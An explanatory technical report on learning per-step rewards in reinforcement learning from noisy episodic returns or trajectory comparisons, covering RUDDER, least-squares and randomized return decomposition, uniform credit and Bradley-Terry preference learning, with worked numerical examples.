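# Learning per-step rewards from noisy episodic returns or from trajectory comparisons

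## Two kinds of label for a whole trajectory

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step the agent observes a state and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state, often partly by chance. One run from start to finish is an episode. The number of steps in it is the horizon, H, and the sequence of states and actions is the trajectory. In the standard setting the agent also receives a number after every action, the per-step reward. The sum of these rewards over a trajectory is the return. The agent looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest average return. Many authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but this report uses undiscounted sums.

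Outside games and simulators, per-step rewards are often missing. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms to plug in a charger, insert an Ethernet cable, fasten a zip tie and drive a small screw. A person watched each attempt and marked it at the end as a success or a failure, and that mark was the only reward. A whole attempt takes 30 to 120 seconds at 50 commands a second, so one mark would have to cover roughly 1,500 to 6,000 steps. If the charger ends up on the table, the mark alone doesn't show whether the grip, the approach or the last push was wrong.

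Researchers call this difficulty credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps are responsible for an outcome. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and lists half a dozen later wordings. Informally, they all describe credit as how much past actions contributed to what happened, but the field has no settled mathematical definition. Feedback in most real problems is noisy and late and carries little information about causes, so it is hard to tell whether a good outcome came from good actions or luck.

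Credit and per-step reward are related but different. In a small example from the survey, an agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching a certain square, and its first move alone determines whether it gets there. The reward comes at the step of arrival, but the credit belongs to the first move. Ordinary reinforcement learning can carry value back from the arrival to the first move, but it does this less well as the number of steps between them grows. Xu and colleagues reduced that number by having an operator hand control to the learning policy only for the hardest 5 to 20 seconds (250 to 1,000 steps) and having the policy choose commands in blocks of ten. Two rival methods that chose one command at a time failed to learn the Ethernet task effectively, which Xu and colleagues attributed to the long horizon. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison did not isolate the effect of the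 horizon, since one of the rivals also lacked the large pretrained model's representation of the scene.

Asking a person to score every step can be impractical. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, give the example of a self-driving car, where a human scorer might refuse such a "Sisyphean" job or take too long over it. They add that repeatedly asking software users for their opinion of an interface may worsen that opinion. The value of a single action can also be unclear. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, use the example of a robot scrambling eggs, where it is hard to specify the reward for one turn of the whisk and much easier to judge the eggs.

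### What a return label and a comparison record

A return label is a number that stands for the return of one trajectory. An instrument may measure it, or a person may give it as a rating. Write r(s, a) for the average reward of taking action a in state s. The usual model of the label Y is then

Y = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H) + noise,

where the noise averages zero. Efroni and colleagues assume that the agent sees this one total together with the list of states and actions it went through. From the full list of rewards anyone can compute the total, but in general nobody can compute the list from one total.

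Most of the mathematics uses a second form of the model, in which d(s, a) is the number of times the state-action pair (s, a) occurs in the trajectory. The label is the sum of d(s, a) × r(s, a) over all pairs, plus the noise. Each labelled trajectory therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown rewards. With enough different trajectories, regression can estimate the rewards.

A comparison records only which of two trajectories, or two segments of trajectories, is the better one. The standard account of it is the Bradley–Terry model. If the two returns are G₁ and G₂, then

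probability of preferring the first = 1 / (1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂)).

Equal returns give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 5 gives 0.99. Christiano and colleagues liken the rule to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which a gap in points predicts how often one player beats the other. They applied it to video clips one or two seconds long. The clips generally began in different states, which makes the comparisons harder to interpret, because a clip can look better just because it started from a better position. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) instead states the rule for two whole trajectories from the same initial state. Zhu and colleagues also note that one may divide all rewards by a constant, the temperature, before applying the formula. A judge with a higher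 temperature chooses more erratically for the same gap in return. Unless somebody fixes the temperature, the unit of the recovered rewards is arbitrary.

Noise only makes a return label less precise, but in comparisons it carries information about how far apart two returns are. That gap can be estimated only from how often the judge picks the worse trajectory. A judge who never erred would reveal the order of the returns but nothing directly about the gaps between them.

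The robot's success mark falls between the two kinds of label. It is a yes or no answer, as in a comparison, but it depends on the absolute level of the return. Du and colleagues model a thumbs-up or thumbs-down by putting a single segment's return through the same S-shaped formula, without subtracting the return of a second segment. This is equivalent to comparing the segment with an imaginary one whose return is zero.

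*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch et al., 2025) collected both labels on the same runs. Evaluators at seven universities ran two robot policies back to back on the same task, from closely matched starting positions. They gave each run a progress score from 0 to 100 and then stated which policy they preferred. Across 612 such pairs, evaluators regularly gave both runs the same score but clearly preferred one, for instance because the robot moved more swiftly or confidently. The instructions partly explain this. Evaluators were told to score the furthest progress on the task, which leaves out speed, but could choose their own grounds for the preference. The two labels may therefore have reflected different rewards, so the tied scores alone don't show that comparisons are a finer measure of the same reward.

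### The assumption that both labels share

Both models assume that the label depends on a sum of rewards, each determined by the current state and action. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives examples where this is natural, such as the distance a robot runs, the time a journey takes, or the number of products a production line makes in an hour. Return decomposition, the family of methods that began with RUDDER in 2019, relies on the same assumption.

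With two possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 1,048,576 action sequences. If the verdict could depend on the sequence in any way, an agent might have to try them all, a worst case that Ren and colleagues point out. If the verdict is a sum of one number per step and action, 40 numbers are enough to determine it for every sequence.

Actual verdicts do not always add up like this. The progress score in RoboArena, for example, records a maximum. Suppose a robot brings an object 60% of the way, lets it slip back to 10% and stops. It scores 60. If it then carries the object from 10% to 60% again, it still scores 60, so the second pass adds nothing, although the same motions added 50 points the first time. No fixed reward for those states and actions fits both passes. The usual fix is to add information to the state, in this case the best progress so far. This also works for the charger,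 where neither alignment nor a push scores anything alone. If the state shows whether the prongs are aligned, the reward can go to a push made in the aligned state. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends partly on what the recorded state includes.

### An example with three steps

In a simple example, there are three possible steps, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 0 and 2. Each trajectory consists of two of them, so AB returns 1, AC returns 3 and BC returns 2.

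An agent that sees these three returns has three equations:

A + B = 1, A + C = 3, B + C = 2.

Adding the two equations that contain A, subtracting the third and halving the result gives A = (1 + 3 − 2) / 2 = 1. The same method gives B = 0 and C = 2, so the agent has recovered all the per-step rewards without observing any of them.

Suppose the learner gets comparisons instead. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge prefers AC to BC with probability 0.73, BC to AB with probability 0.73, and AC to AB with probability 0.88. The corresponding log-odds, 1, 1 and 2, are the differences in total reward. AC and BC share the step C, so A − B = 1. In the same way, C − A = 1 and C − B = 2. The comparisons determine only these differences. Rewards of 11, 10 and 12 would produce the same preferences as 1, 0 and 2, because every trajectory has two steps and so gains the same 20 points. Christiano and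 colleagues call the position of the rewards "underdetermined" and normalize them to an average of zero, and Zhu and colleagues require the reward parameters to sum to zero. In the example, that convention gives 0, −1 and 1. Whether the missing level matters depends mainly on whether episodes differ in length.

Nobody observes the probabilities directly. Each comparison of AC with BC yields one verdict, which favours the worse trajectory 27% of the time. The agent has to estimate the probability of 0.73 from repeated verdicts or from many related pairs.

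### Three sources of randomness

Real labels scatter for three separate reasons. One is chance in the transitions. Suppose the agent takes step A and aims for C, but slips into B half the time. The same plan then returns 3 on some runs and 1 on others. Returns matched to the plan average 2, with a scatter of 1 on either side. This scatter disappears when returns are matched to the steps that actually occurred, because each of the two trajectories has an exact return. Efroni and colleagues therefore regress on the observed visit counts. The counts a policy should produce on average depend on the transition probabilities, which the agent may also have to learn, and errors in those probabilities would distort the reward estimates.

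This protection covers only what is in the recorded state. In the charger task, the robot cannot always see the prongs and the socket clearly. If a misalignment decides the outcome but is missing from the recorded state, its effect on the label is noise.

The rewards themselves can also vary. Step C may have an average reward of 2, but its reward may be 1.5 in one trajectory and 2.5 in another. Visit counts can't explain this difference, since the same steps occurred both times. Efroni and colleagues let each reward vary independently between 0 and 1, which caps its variance at 1/4 and the variance of the return over H steps at H/4. For 100 steps, the standard deviation of the return is then at most 5, on a scale from 0 to 100. That is small compared with the whole return, but it can be large compared with the reward of a single step, which is at most 1 and is what we want to estimate. Du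 and colleagues similarly assume that the noise at every step averages zero and is independent of the transitions.

The label can also be wrong because the gauge is off or the rater misjudges. Neither Efroni and colleagues nor Du and colleagues include a separate term for this error. In their models the agent receives the exact total of the varying rewards, so "return plus noise" has to cover both the variation in rewards and the error in the label. A second rating of the same recording would help to separate the two, because the rewards in it are already fixed and only the rater's error can change.

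If the return of AB in the three-step example is mislabeled as 1.6 instead of 1, and the other two returns are correct, the equations give per-step rewards of 1.3, 0.3 and 1.7.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| From three exact returns | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| From exact preference probabilities, sum set to zero | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| From returns, with AB read as 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

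The error of 0.6 raises the estimates for A and B by 0.3 each. It also lowers the estimate for C by 0.3, even though C is not in the misread trajectory, because A is now too high and the estimates for A and C must still add up to the correct return of AC. The three steps stay in the same order, but C's lead over A shrinks from 1 to 0.4. If errors do not average to zero, collecting more labels does not remove their effect. For example, a generous rater who adds 0.5 to every trajectory's return raises all three estimates by 0.25, and more labels from that rater will not correct them. If the same rater compared two trajectories instead, the 0.5 would cancel because it is added to both.

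Comparisons also have label errors. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only average rewards, so the only randomness is in the rater's choice, and mistakes become extremely rare as the reward gap grows. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic because people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the answer is, so they assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. This lowers the probability of preferring AC to AB from 0.88 to 0.84, and no gap can push a preference probability above 0.95. If raters do behave this way and the fit ignores it, the estimated gap between AC and AB is about 1.7 when the true gap is 2.

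## How a return is split into per-step rewards

Some methods for splitting a return predict the final return after every step and use the change in the prediction as that step's reward, which measures the step's credit. Others look for a fixed reward for each state-action pair so that the rewards along a trajectory add up to its return. The two approaches have different targets, so they can give different rewards for the same step without either being wrong. Noise in the return also affects them differently.

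### Rewarding a change in the expected return

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) starts from the Q-value of an action, which is the average return when the agent takes that action in a given state and follows its policy afterwards. It is the sum of the expected immediate reward and the expected future rewards. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, nearly all of the Q-value lies in the future part, which is hard to estimate. Temporal-difference learning corrects each estimate using the next one, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of corrections it needs grows exponentially with the delay. Monte Carlo learning averages complete returns, so every chance event later in the episode adds variance. The goal of RUDDER is to move the reward to earlier steps until the expected future reward is zero everywhere, so that the Q-value is just the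 average immediate reward.

Redistributing an episode's reward over its steps must not change which policy is best. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two decision processes return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both, so they have the same optimal policies. Any rule that spreads an episode's return over its steps without changing the total meets this condition, even if it puts the reward in unhelpful places. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) applies the same principle to single turns of a conversation, and *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that redistribution in a team preserves the direction of each agent's policy update. The guarantee applies to the return as labelled, so if a rater consistently overrates showy behaviour, redistribution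 preserves the policy that is best by that rater's scores.

A redistribution is optimal, in the sense of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, if the expected future reward is zero after every step. They prove that, for a fixed policy, this happens exactly when the average reward for a step is

Q-value of this step − Q-value of the previous step,

with both Q-values taken from the original problem, where the reward comes at the end. The reason is short. No reward arrives between the two steps, so the average of the next Q-value must equal the present one, and the expected change is zero.

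In the three-step example (A = 1, B = 0, C = 2), suppose that after A the agent picks B or C with equal probability, and that after B it always picks C. The expected return is (1 + 3) / 2 = 2 after a first step A and also 2 after a first step B, so either first step gets a reward of 2. The second step gets the actual return minus 2, which is 3 − 2 = 1 for C in AC, 1 − 2 = −1 for B in AB, and 2 − 2 = 0 for C in BC. The rewards in each trajectory still add up to its return, and the second-step rewards average zero after either first step.

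C earns 1 after A and 0 after B, so its reward depends on history. Fixed rewards for the second step could not match the returns while keeping the expected future reward at zero. For the expected future reward to be zero after B, C would have to earn 0. For it to be zero after A, the rewards of B and C would have to cancel, so B would also earn 0. AB and AC would then have the same total, although their returns are 1 and 3. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove more generally that an optimal redistribution usually cannot depend on the current state and action alone. It is enough for it to depend on the previous state and action as well.

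Redistributed rewards can depend on the history as well as the current state and action, which violates an assumption of many learning algorithms. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that this does limited harm. Averaged over the histories that lead to a state, an action's redistributed reward equals its original Q-value minus an amount that depends only on the state, so the actions available in that state keep their order.

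The redistribution also depends on the policy. If the agent learns to always follow A with C, the expected return after A rises to 3. A then gets 3 and C gets 0, so the reward at the first step shows that A is a better start than B. The predictions must be updated as the policy changes. According to Ren and colleagues, RUDDER's weaknesses include its need for episodes from the current policy and the difficulty of predicting a return far ahead.

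If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected return is the probability of success. Suppose a robot has a 40% chance of plugging in a charger, and lining up the prongs raises this to 70%. The alignment step gets a reward of 0.3. The final push gets another 0.3 if it succeeds and −0.7 if it fails. If the operator mislabels a random 10% of attempts, an attempt with a true success probability of p is labeled a success with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. This shrinks every change in probability by a fifth but doesn't change how the steps rank by reward.

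### Learning to predict the return

Nobody knows the Q-values in advance, so RUDDER trains a long short-term memory (LSTM) network on finished episodes to predict the return. An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence item by item and carries a memory forward. It predicts the final return after every step. The reward for a step is the change in this prediction from before the step to after it, and the agent trains on these rewards. RUDDER trains the LSTM again as new episodes arrive. It also keeps episodes with surprising returns in a separate buffer and trains the LSTM more often on those with large prediction errors.

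Taking differences is one form of contribution analysis, which measures how much each step contributed to a prediction. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also consider integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which trace a network's final output back to its inputs. They prefer differences because the other two methods use information from later in the episode to score a step, which can make the rewards more variable. They reject sensitivity analysis, which measures how the prediction responds to a small change in an action, because an action can be decisive even if a slightly different version of it would have had the same effect.

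The choice of network matters because the method turns prediction errors into rewards. An ordinary feedforward network predicts the return separately at each state. If it predicts 5.0 at one step and 5.3 at the next, the agent receives a reward of 0.3 even if nothing important happened. An LSTM's predictions tend to stay constant unless something new enters its memory, and successive predictions share much of their error, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that RUDDER can still produce spurious rewards. The LSTM also has difficulty with very long sequences.

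Late states can also reveal the outcome. A picture of the charger in its socket is enough to predict success, so the network may learn to read the last picture and ignore the movements that put the charger there. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". They address it by feeding the network the changes between successive state-action pairs, assuming that these changes are statistically independent. This assumption can hold only roughly for a moving robot, because each movement leads into the next. In their Atari experiments, the network received the current picture as well as the change in pixels, so it may still have had some of the information that reveals the outcome.

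The rewards RUDDER predicts rarely add up exactly to the noisy observed return, so it adds the remainder as an extra reward after the last step. Suppose the network has learned the three-step example correctly, and the label for AB is again 1.6. A still gets 2 and B gets −1, and the extra reward is 0.6. An agent that estimates Q-values from immediate rewards alone doesn't pass this error back to A. In their experiments, Arjona-Medina and colleagues also spread the remainder evenly, which puts a little of the noise into every step and here gives 2.3 and −0.7.

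The correction is necessary for exact return equivalence, but it treats noisy labels and bad predictions the same way. Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that the two can't be told apart early in training. The remainder is only noise if the network is right, but if the network has missed a decisive step, the remainder contains useful information, and dropping it would discard part of the goal. The buffer of surprising episodes has the same weakness, because an episode whose return was recorded with a large error also has a large prediction error and would be used for training more often.

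### Fitting rewards that add up to the return

Least-squares return decomposition takes the other approach. A model gives each state-action pair a reward r̂(s, a), and training adjusts the model to reduce

(Y − [r̂(s₁, a₁) + … + r̂(s_H, a_H)])²,

averaged over the labelled trajectories, where Y is the return label. The model may be a table with one number per pair or a neural network. The agent then learns from r̂ as if it were an ordinary reward. Since r̂ depends only on the current state and action, standard algorithms can use it directly.

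With a small table, the minimum has an explicit formula. Efroni and colleagues regularize the problem by adding a positive λ times the sum of the squared rewards to the total squared error. This makes the solution unique even when the data do not determine every reward, but also pulls the estimates towards zero. In the three-step example, λ = 1 changes the estimates from 1, 0 and 2 to 0.8, 0.3 and 1.3.

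If the noise averages zero for every trajectory, the method's expected squared error is the error in predicting the true return plus the variance of the noise. The choice of r̂ doesn't affect this variance, so with unlimited data, noise raises the loss but doesn't change the best-fitting rewards. Unlike RUDDER, the method doesn't correct for the remainder at the end, so the agent receives only the fitted rewards. This shields it from the noise in any single label, but it also loses whatever the model failed to fit.

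Real datasets are small for this purpose. A hundred trajectories of 1,000 steps contain 100,000 steps but only 100 labels. If the states are continuous, few of them ever repeat, and a flexible network can match all 100 labels in many ways. For example, it could assign each trajectory's whole return, including the noise, to one unusual state, which would reduce the squared error to zero but produce useless rewards. Ren and colleagues call the problem ill-posed for this reason. They also note that training takes a lot of computation, because the network must evaluate every step of a trajectory to use its single label.

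### Giving every step the same credit

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, avoid fitting a reward model altogether. They reward a state-action pair with the average return of all the trajectories that contain it:

guidance reward of (s, a) = average of Y over trajectories that include (s, a).

This amounts to dividing each return equally among the trajectory's steps, then averaging the shares each state-action pair has received. Gangwani and colleagues regard equal division as the natural choice when nothing is known about which steps matter. They derive it by changing the learning objective so that each trajectory is valued by the average return of past trajectories that cross it at some step, rather than by its own return.

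The simple form of Gangwani and colleagues' algorithm, Iterative Relative Credit Refinement (IRCR), keeps a list of returns for each state-action pair. After every episode, it adds the episode's return to the list of each pair that occurred. A pair's reward is the average of its list, after the returns are rescaled so that the lowest so far is 0 and the highest is 1. As the agent improves, new returns enter the lists and the rewards change. Gangwani and colleagues do not prove that this process converges, but they support the claim with an analogy to the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly selects the best candidates from a population.

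In the three-step example, A occurs in AB and AC, so its average return is 2. The averages for B and C are 1.5 and 2.5. Dividing by the two steps in each trajectory gives 1, 0.75 and 1.25. The order is right, but the gaps are too small because each step's average includes the rewards of the other steps in its trajectories. More data would not fix this. After nine runs of AC and one each of AB and BC, A gets 1.4 and C gets 1.45, although C is worth twice as much as A. If the returns were exact, least squares would still recover the true rewards of 1, 0 and 2 for A, B and C from the same runs.

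The next table shows how the misreading of AB as 1.6 affects these methods when each of the three trajectories occurs once.

| | A | B | C | C's lead over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, exact returns | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Least squares, AB misread | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Regularized (λ = 1), exact returns | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Regularized (λ = 1), AB misread | 0.98 | 0.48 | 1.18 | 0.2 |
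| Uniform credit, exact returns | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Uniform credit, AB misread | 1.15 | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.1 |

The misreading changes the regularized and uniform estimates less than the least-squares ones, but C's lead over A falls by 60% in every case. The regularized and uniform methods shrink the difference between the steps along with the error, so they are no better at identifying which step is worth more. Shrinking can help when the data are uneven, because regularization then shrinks the most those combinations of rewards that the data determine least precisely, which are also the ones that noise distorts most.

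Averaging reduces noise for pairs that occur often. If the noise in each return has a standard deviation of 5, the average of 25 independent returns has a standard error of 1. Rescaling is more sensitive to noise because the algorithm keeps the highest return it has ever recorded. If ordinary returns lie between 0 and 10 and a faulty gauge once gives a return of 100, all ordinary returns from then on fall in the bottom tenth of the scale.

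The version for large problems gives each stored step the rescaled return of the one trajectory it came from, without explicitly averaging across trajectories. If noise inflates a trajectory's return, all its steps therefore get rewards that are too high. Gangwani and colleagues argue that this is harmless in practice because the network that estimates Q-values generalizes across similar steps. That network must then do the averaging. It can if similar steps occur in many trajectories with independent errors in their returns, but its estimates for a rarely visited region may keep the error of a single return.

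### Predicting the return from a sample of steps

Ren and colleagues' randomized return decomposition (RRD) connects least squares with uniform credit. To estimate the return, RRD picks K of the trajectory's H steps at random, adds up the model's predicted rewards for those steps, and multiplies the sum by H/K. For example, if the predicted rewards for 64 of 1,000 steps add up to 3.2, the estimated return is 3.2 × 1,000 / 64 = 50. The loss is the squared difference between the label Y and this estimate.

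Let S be the sum of the predicted rewards over the whole trajectory and Ŝ the scaled sum over the sample. Every step has the same chance of selection, so Ŝ averages to S over all possible samples. Write the error as (Y − S) + (S − Ŝ) and square it:

(Y − Ŝ)² = (Y − S)² + 2(Y − S)(S − Ŝ) + (S − Ŝ)².

Over many samples from the same trajectory, Y and S stay fixed and S − Ŝ averages zero, so the middle term vanishes. The last term averages to the variance of Ŝ. The loss is therefore

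average of (Y − Ŝ)² = (Y − S)² + variance of Ŝ.

The first term is the least-squares loss. If V is the variance of the predicted rewards among the steps of the trajectory, the standard formula for sampling without repetition gives

variance of Ŝ = H² × V × (H − K) / (K × (H − 1)).

This second term penalizes differences between the predicted rewards of the steps in a trajectory. It is zero if the rewards are all equal and grows as they become more uneven.

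K sets the strength of the penalty. At K = H the sample contains every step, so the penalty disappears and the method becomes ordinary least squares. At K = 1 the model predicts the whole return from a single step. The best prediction is the average return of the trajectories that contain the step, and dividing it by H gives the step's reward. If all trajectories have the same length and the model is flexible enough, this is uniform credit apart from the factor 1/H. Values of K between 1 and H mix the two methods. Ren and colleagues use K = 64 for episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so each label requires only 64 evaluations of the network.

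The harm the penalty does depends on how unevenly the true rewards are spread across steps. In one example, episodes last 1,000 steps and half of them succeed. A successful episode has one decisive step worth 1 and 999 ordinary steps worth 0 each, while a failed episode has only ordinary steps. Minimizing the loss over the rewards for these two kinds of step gives the following results.

| Steps sampled (K) | Reward for the decisive step | Reward for an ordinary step | Predicted return, success | Predicted return, failure |
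|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 64 | 0.034 | 0.0005 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With K = 64, the decisive step is missing from about 94% of the samples, and in those the model can fit a successful return only by raising the rewards of ordinary steps. The decisive step's reward is still about 70 times that of an ordinary step, but a failed episode now has a predicted return of 0.48. If the agent could also take a quite different route that reliably returns 0.4, a model that fits this route correctly would rank it below a guaranteed failure. For a running robot that earns similar amounts at every step, V is small and the same penalty does little harm.

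Label noise appears only in the first term of the loss, just as in plain least squares. The penalty helps indirectly by raising the loss when a flexible model fits one misread return by assigning a large reward to one unusual step. Sampling steps also adds noise. If the predicted rewards in a 1,000-step trajectory have a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate from 64 steps typically misses the full sum by about 12. This error averages out over many samples, and the penalty keeps it small by keeping the rewards similar.

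To test whether the penalty helps, Ren and colleagues built a second version that also samples short subsets but subtracts an estimate of the variance, which leaves the pure least-squares loss. The version with the penalty did better in most of their simulated tasks. The benefit of smoothing therefore seems to outweigh the bias it adds in those tasks, although the result could well be different in tasks with one decisive step.

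### Cutting trajectories and reducing the inputs

Two later methods keep the squared error but change what the model has to learn. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cuts each trajectory in two at a random point. A recurrent network scores each part and is trained to make the two scores sum to the return. After training, the reward for a step is the score of the trajectory up to and including that step, minus the score of the trajectory before it.

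This difference depends on the whole preceding history, as in RUDDER. A second network therefore takes only the current state and action as input and learns the average difference over all the histories that led there. Lin and colleagues prove that these averages add up to the expected return if the scores fit. Long-run values calculated from them differ from the true values only by an amount that depends on the state, so the best action in each state remains the same. In practice the guarantee is approximate and depends on how well the scores fit at the cuts.

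Lin and colleagues also present the method as relaxing the assumption that returns are sums of step rewards, because the score of a part can be any function of it, but this extra freedom is limited. If the two scores add up to the return exactly at every cut, moving the cut one step later must raise the first score by as much as it lowers the second. The rise cannot depend on later steps, and the equal fall cannot depend on earlier ones. If every history that leads to a state can be followed by every possible continuation, both must therefore depend only on the step itself, which makes the return a sum of step rewards. The network can represent other kinds of return only if its scores fail to add up to the return at some cuts.

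A trajectory of 1,000 steps can be cut at 1,000 points, and Lin and colleagues count each cut as an additional training sample. The cuts help constrain the per-step scores, but they add no information about the noise in the return. If the measured return is 5 points too high, the equations from all 1,000 cuts contain the same 5-point error. Only returns from other trajectories can average it out.

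*Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a large language model to reduce the number of inputs. The language model receives a description of the task and the meaning of each number in the state. It writes several candidate programs that turn a state and action into a short list of relevant factors, then combines the programs into an improved version. For the charger, these factors might be the distance to the socket and the angle of the prongs. The program runs on random states, and the language model uses any error messages to repair the code until it works. A small network, fitted to the returns by ordinary least squares, then converts the factors into a reward.

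With fewer irrelevant inputs, the network has fewer ways to fit noise. Qu and colleagues also argue mathematically that removing redundant inputs makes the reward model more accurate. The benefit depends on which factors the language model chooses. If success depends on the force on the plug and the language model's program leaves force out, the effect of force becomes noise that more labels cannot remove. The automatic check would not catch this because it only tests whether the code runs.

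### Estimating the noise along with the reward

All the methods so far give each step a single number. Xiao and Jiao (2025), in *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, instead predict a normal distribution for the reward of each state-action pair, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. They train the two together on the returns, one step at a time. For step i, the algorithm draws a random reward for every other step from its predicted distribution and subtracts these rewards from the return. What is left over is a noisy reading of the reward for step i. The loss for the step is

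log σᵢ + (leftover − μᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²),

and the algorithm averages this over the trajectory.

A large σ makes the second term smaller, so errors in unpredictable regions affect the means less. The logarithm penalizes large σ, which keeps the model from lowering its loss by making σ large everywhere. For a single step with a fixed error, the best σ equals the size of the error. If σ is 1 everywhere and the algorithm uses means instead of random draws, the method reduces to ordinary least squares. Xiao and Jiao also describe a version with a skewed distribution for rewards that are usually moderate but occasionally extreme.

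This is the most direct attempt among these methods to handle noisy returns, and it should help when some parts of the state space lead to much noisier labels than others. If the noise is the same everywhere, σ is constant and errors have the same relative weights as in least squares. A large σ in some region may mean either that the labels there are noisy or that the model is wrong about how rewards arise there. In the second case, the method gives less weight to the episodes that could improve the model most.

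The fitted σ does not measure the noise of a single step either, because the leftover contains the error of the entire return. In the earlier case of 100 steps with independent rewards, the standard deviation is 0.5 for a step and 5 for the return. If the means are correct and all steps share one σ, the loss is lowest at σ = 5, ten times the true value for a step. The relative sizes of σ can still be useful as weights, but the values are badly misleading as error bars on the step rewards. A direct likelihood for the return would compare the sum of the step variances with the scatter of the returns, which would give the correct 0.5 for each step in this example.

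Xiao and Jiao also motivate their method by claiming that earlier approaches ignore dependence between steps. They measured strong correlations between successive rewards in several simulated robots, up to 0.97 for a humanoid learning to stand up. But successive states of a moving body resemble each other, so a reward that depends only on the current state and action would produce such correlations too. In their own model, μ and σ also depend only on the current state and action. Training links the steps of a trajectory through their shared return, as least squares already does.

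## How comparisons of segments yield per-step rewards

A model can learn per-step rewards from comparisons much as it does in least-squares return decomposition. Because a comparison gives no number to divide among the steps, the model's summed rewards for two segments must instead predict which one the judge prefers. Christiano and colleagues used this idea in a procedure for training neural networks, and many later methods follow it closely.

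### The training loop

The agent acts in its environment and improves its policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, using rewards from a neural network. Meanwhile, a person compares pairs of short clips from the agent's trajectories, and a separate training process fits the reward network to those comparisons.

The person can pick a clip, call a tie, or say that the clips can't be compared. The label y is 1 if the person picks the first clip, 0 for the second and 0.5 for a tie, and the system discards the rest. Putting the sums of the predicted rewards in the two clips, S₁ and S₂, into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the predicted probability p that the person picks the first. The logistic loss is

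−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

If the network gives the first clip a 0.88 probability of being preferred, the loss is 0.13 when the person picks that clip and 2.1 when the person picks the other.

Christiano and colleagues usually train three reward networks, each on its own random resample of the labels. The system draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and requests labels for those where the three predicted probabilities differ most. This is better than choosing the pairs with predictions closest to 0.5, because when all three networks predict 0.5, the clips may be equally good, which would make the label random. Predictions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 mean that the labels so far don't determine which clip is better. But all three networks can make the same error, and in some tasks this method did worse than choosing pairs at random.

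The system then rescales each network's rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread, and averages the rewards across the three networks. The zero level is arbitrary. This would matter if the agent could end an episode early, because an agent that expected below-average rewards would gain by stopping. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks, but their reason was that an ending can reveal that the agent has failed.

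The loop has to repeat because a better policy reaches situations that don't appear in the early clips. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Even with repeated labelling, the 5,500 comparisons used in the Atari games, each between two 25-step clips, cover only 275,000 steps, just over half a percent of the 50 million steps of training.

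Many later systems learn repeatedly from stored steps, so they must recalculate the rewards for those steps whenever the reward network changes. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) does this for simulated robots, and *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) does it for traffic control, with a language model as the judge. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model compares scenes from a robot arm's attempts, in pairs or in larger groups. For larger groups, the Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry by treating a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining item.

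### Why the segments are short

Christiano and colleagues found that people judging very short clips spent much of their time just understanding them, while for longer clips the judging time grew roughly in proportion to the length. They tried to use the shortest clips in this proportional range, which were 15 to 60 steps long in the robot tasks and 25 in the Atari games. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. Longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work on whole trajectories, with less than ten times as much human time.

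Short segments also help with credit assignment, because far fewer steps could have decided a preference between 25-step segments than one between 1,000-step segments. Single-step segments would remove the ambiguity, but as *CoRe* (2026) points out, a preference between single states carries little information. Christiano and colleagues would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results from single frames.

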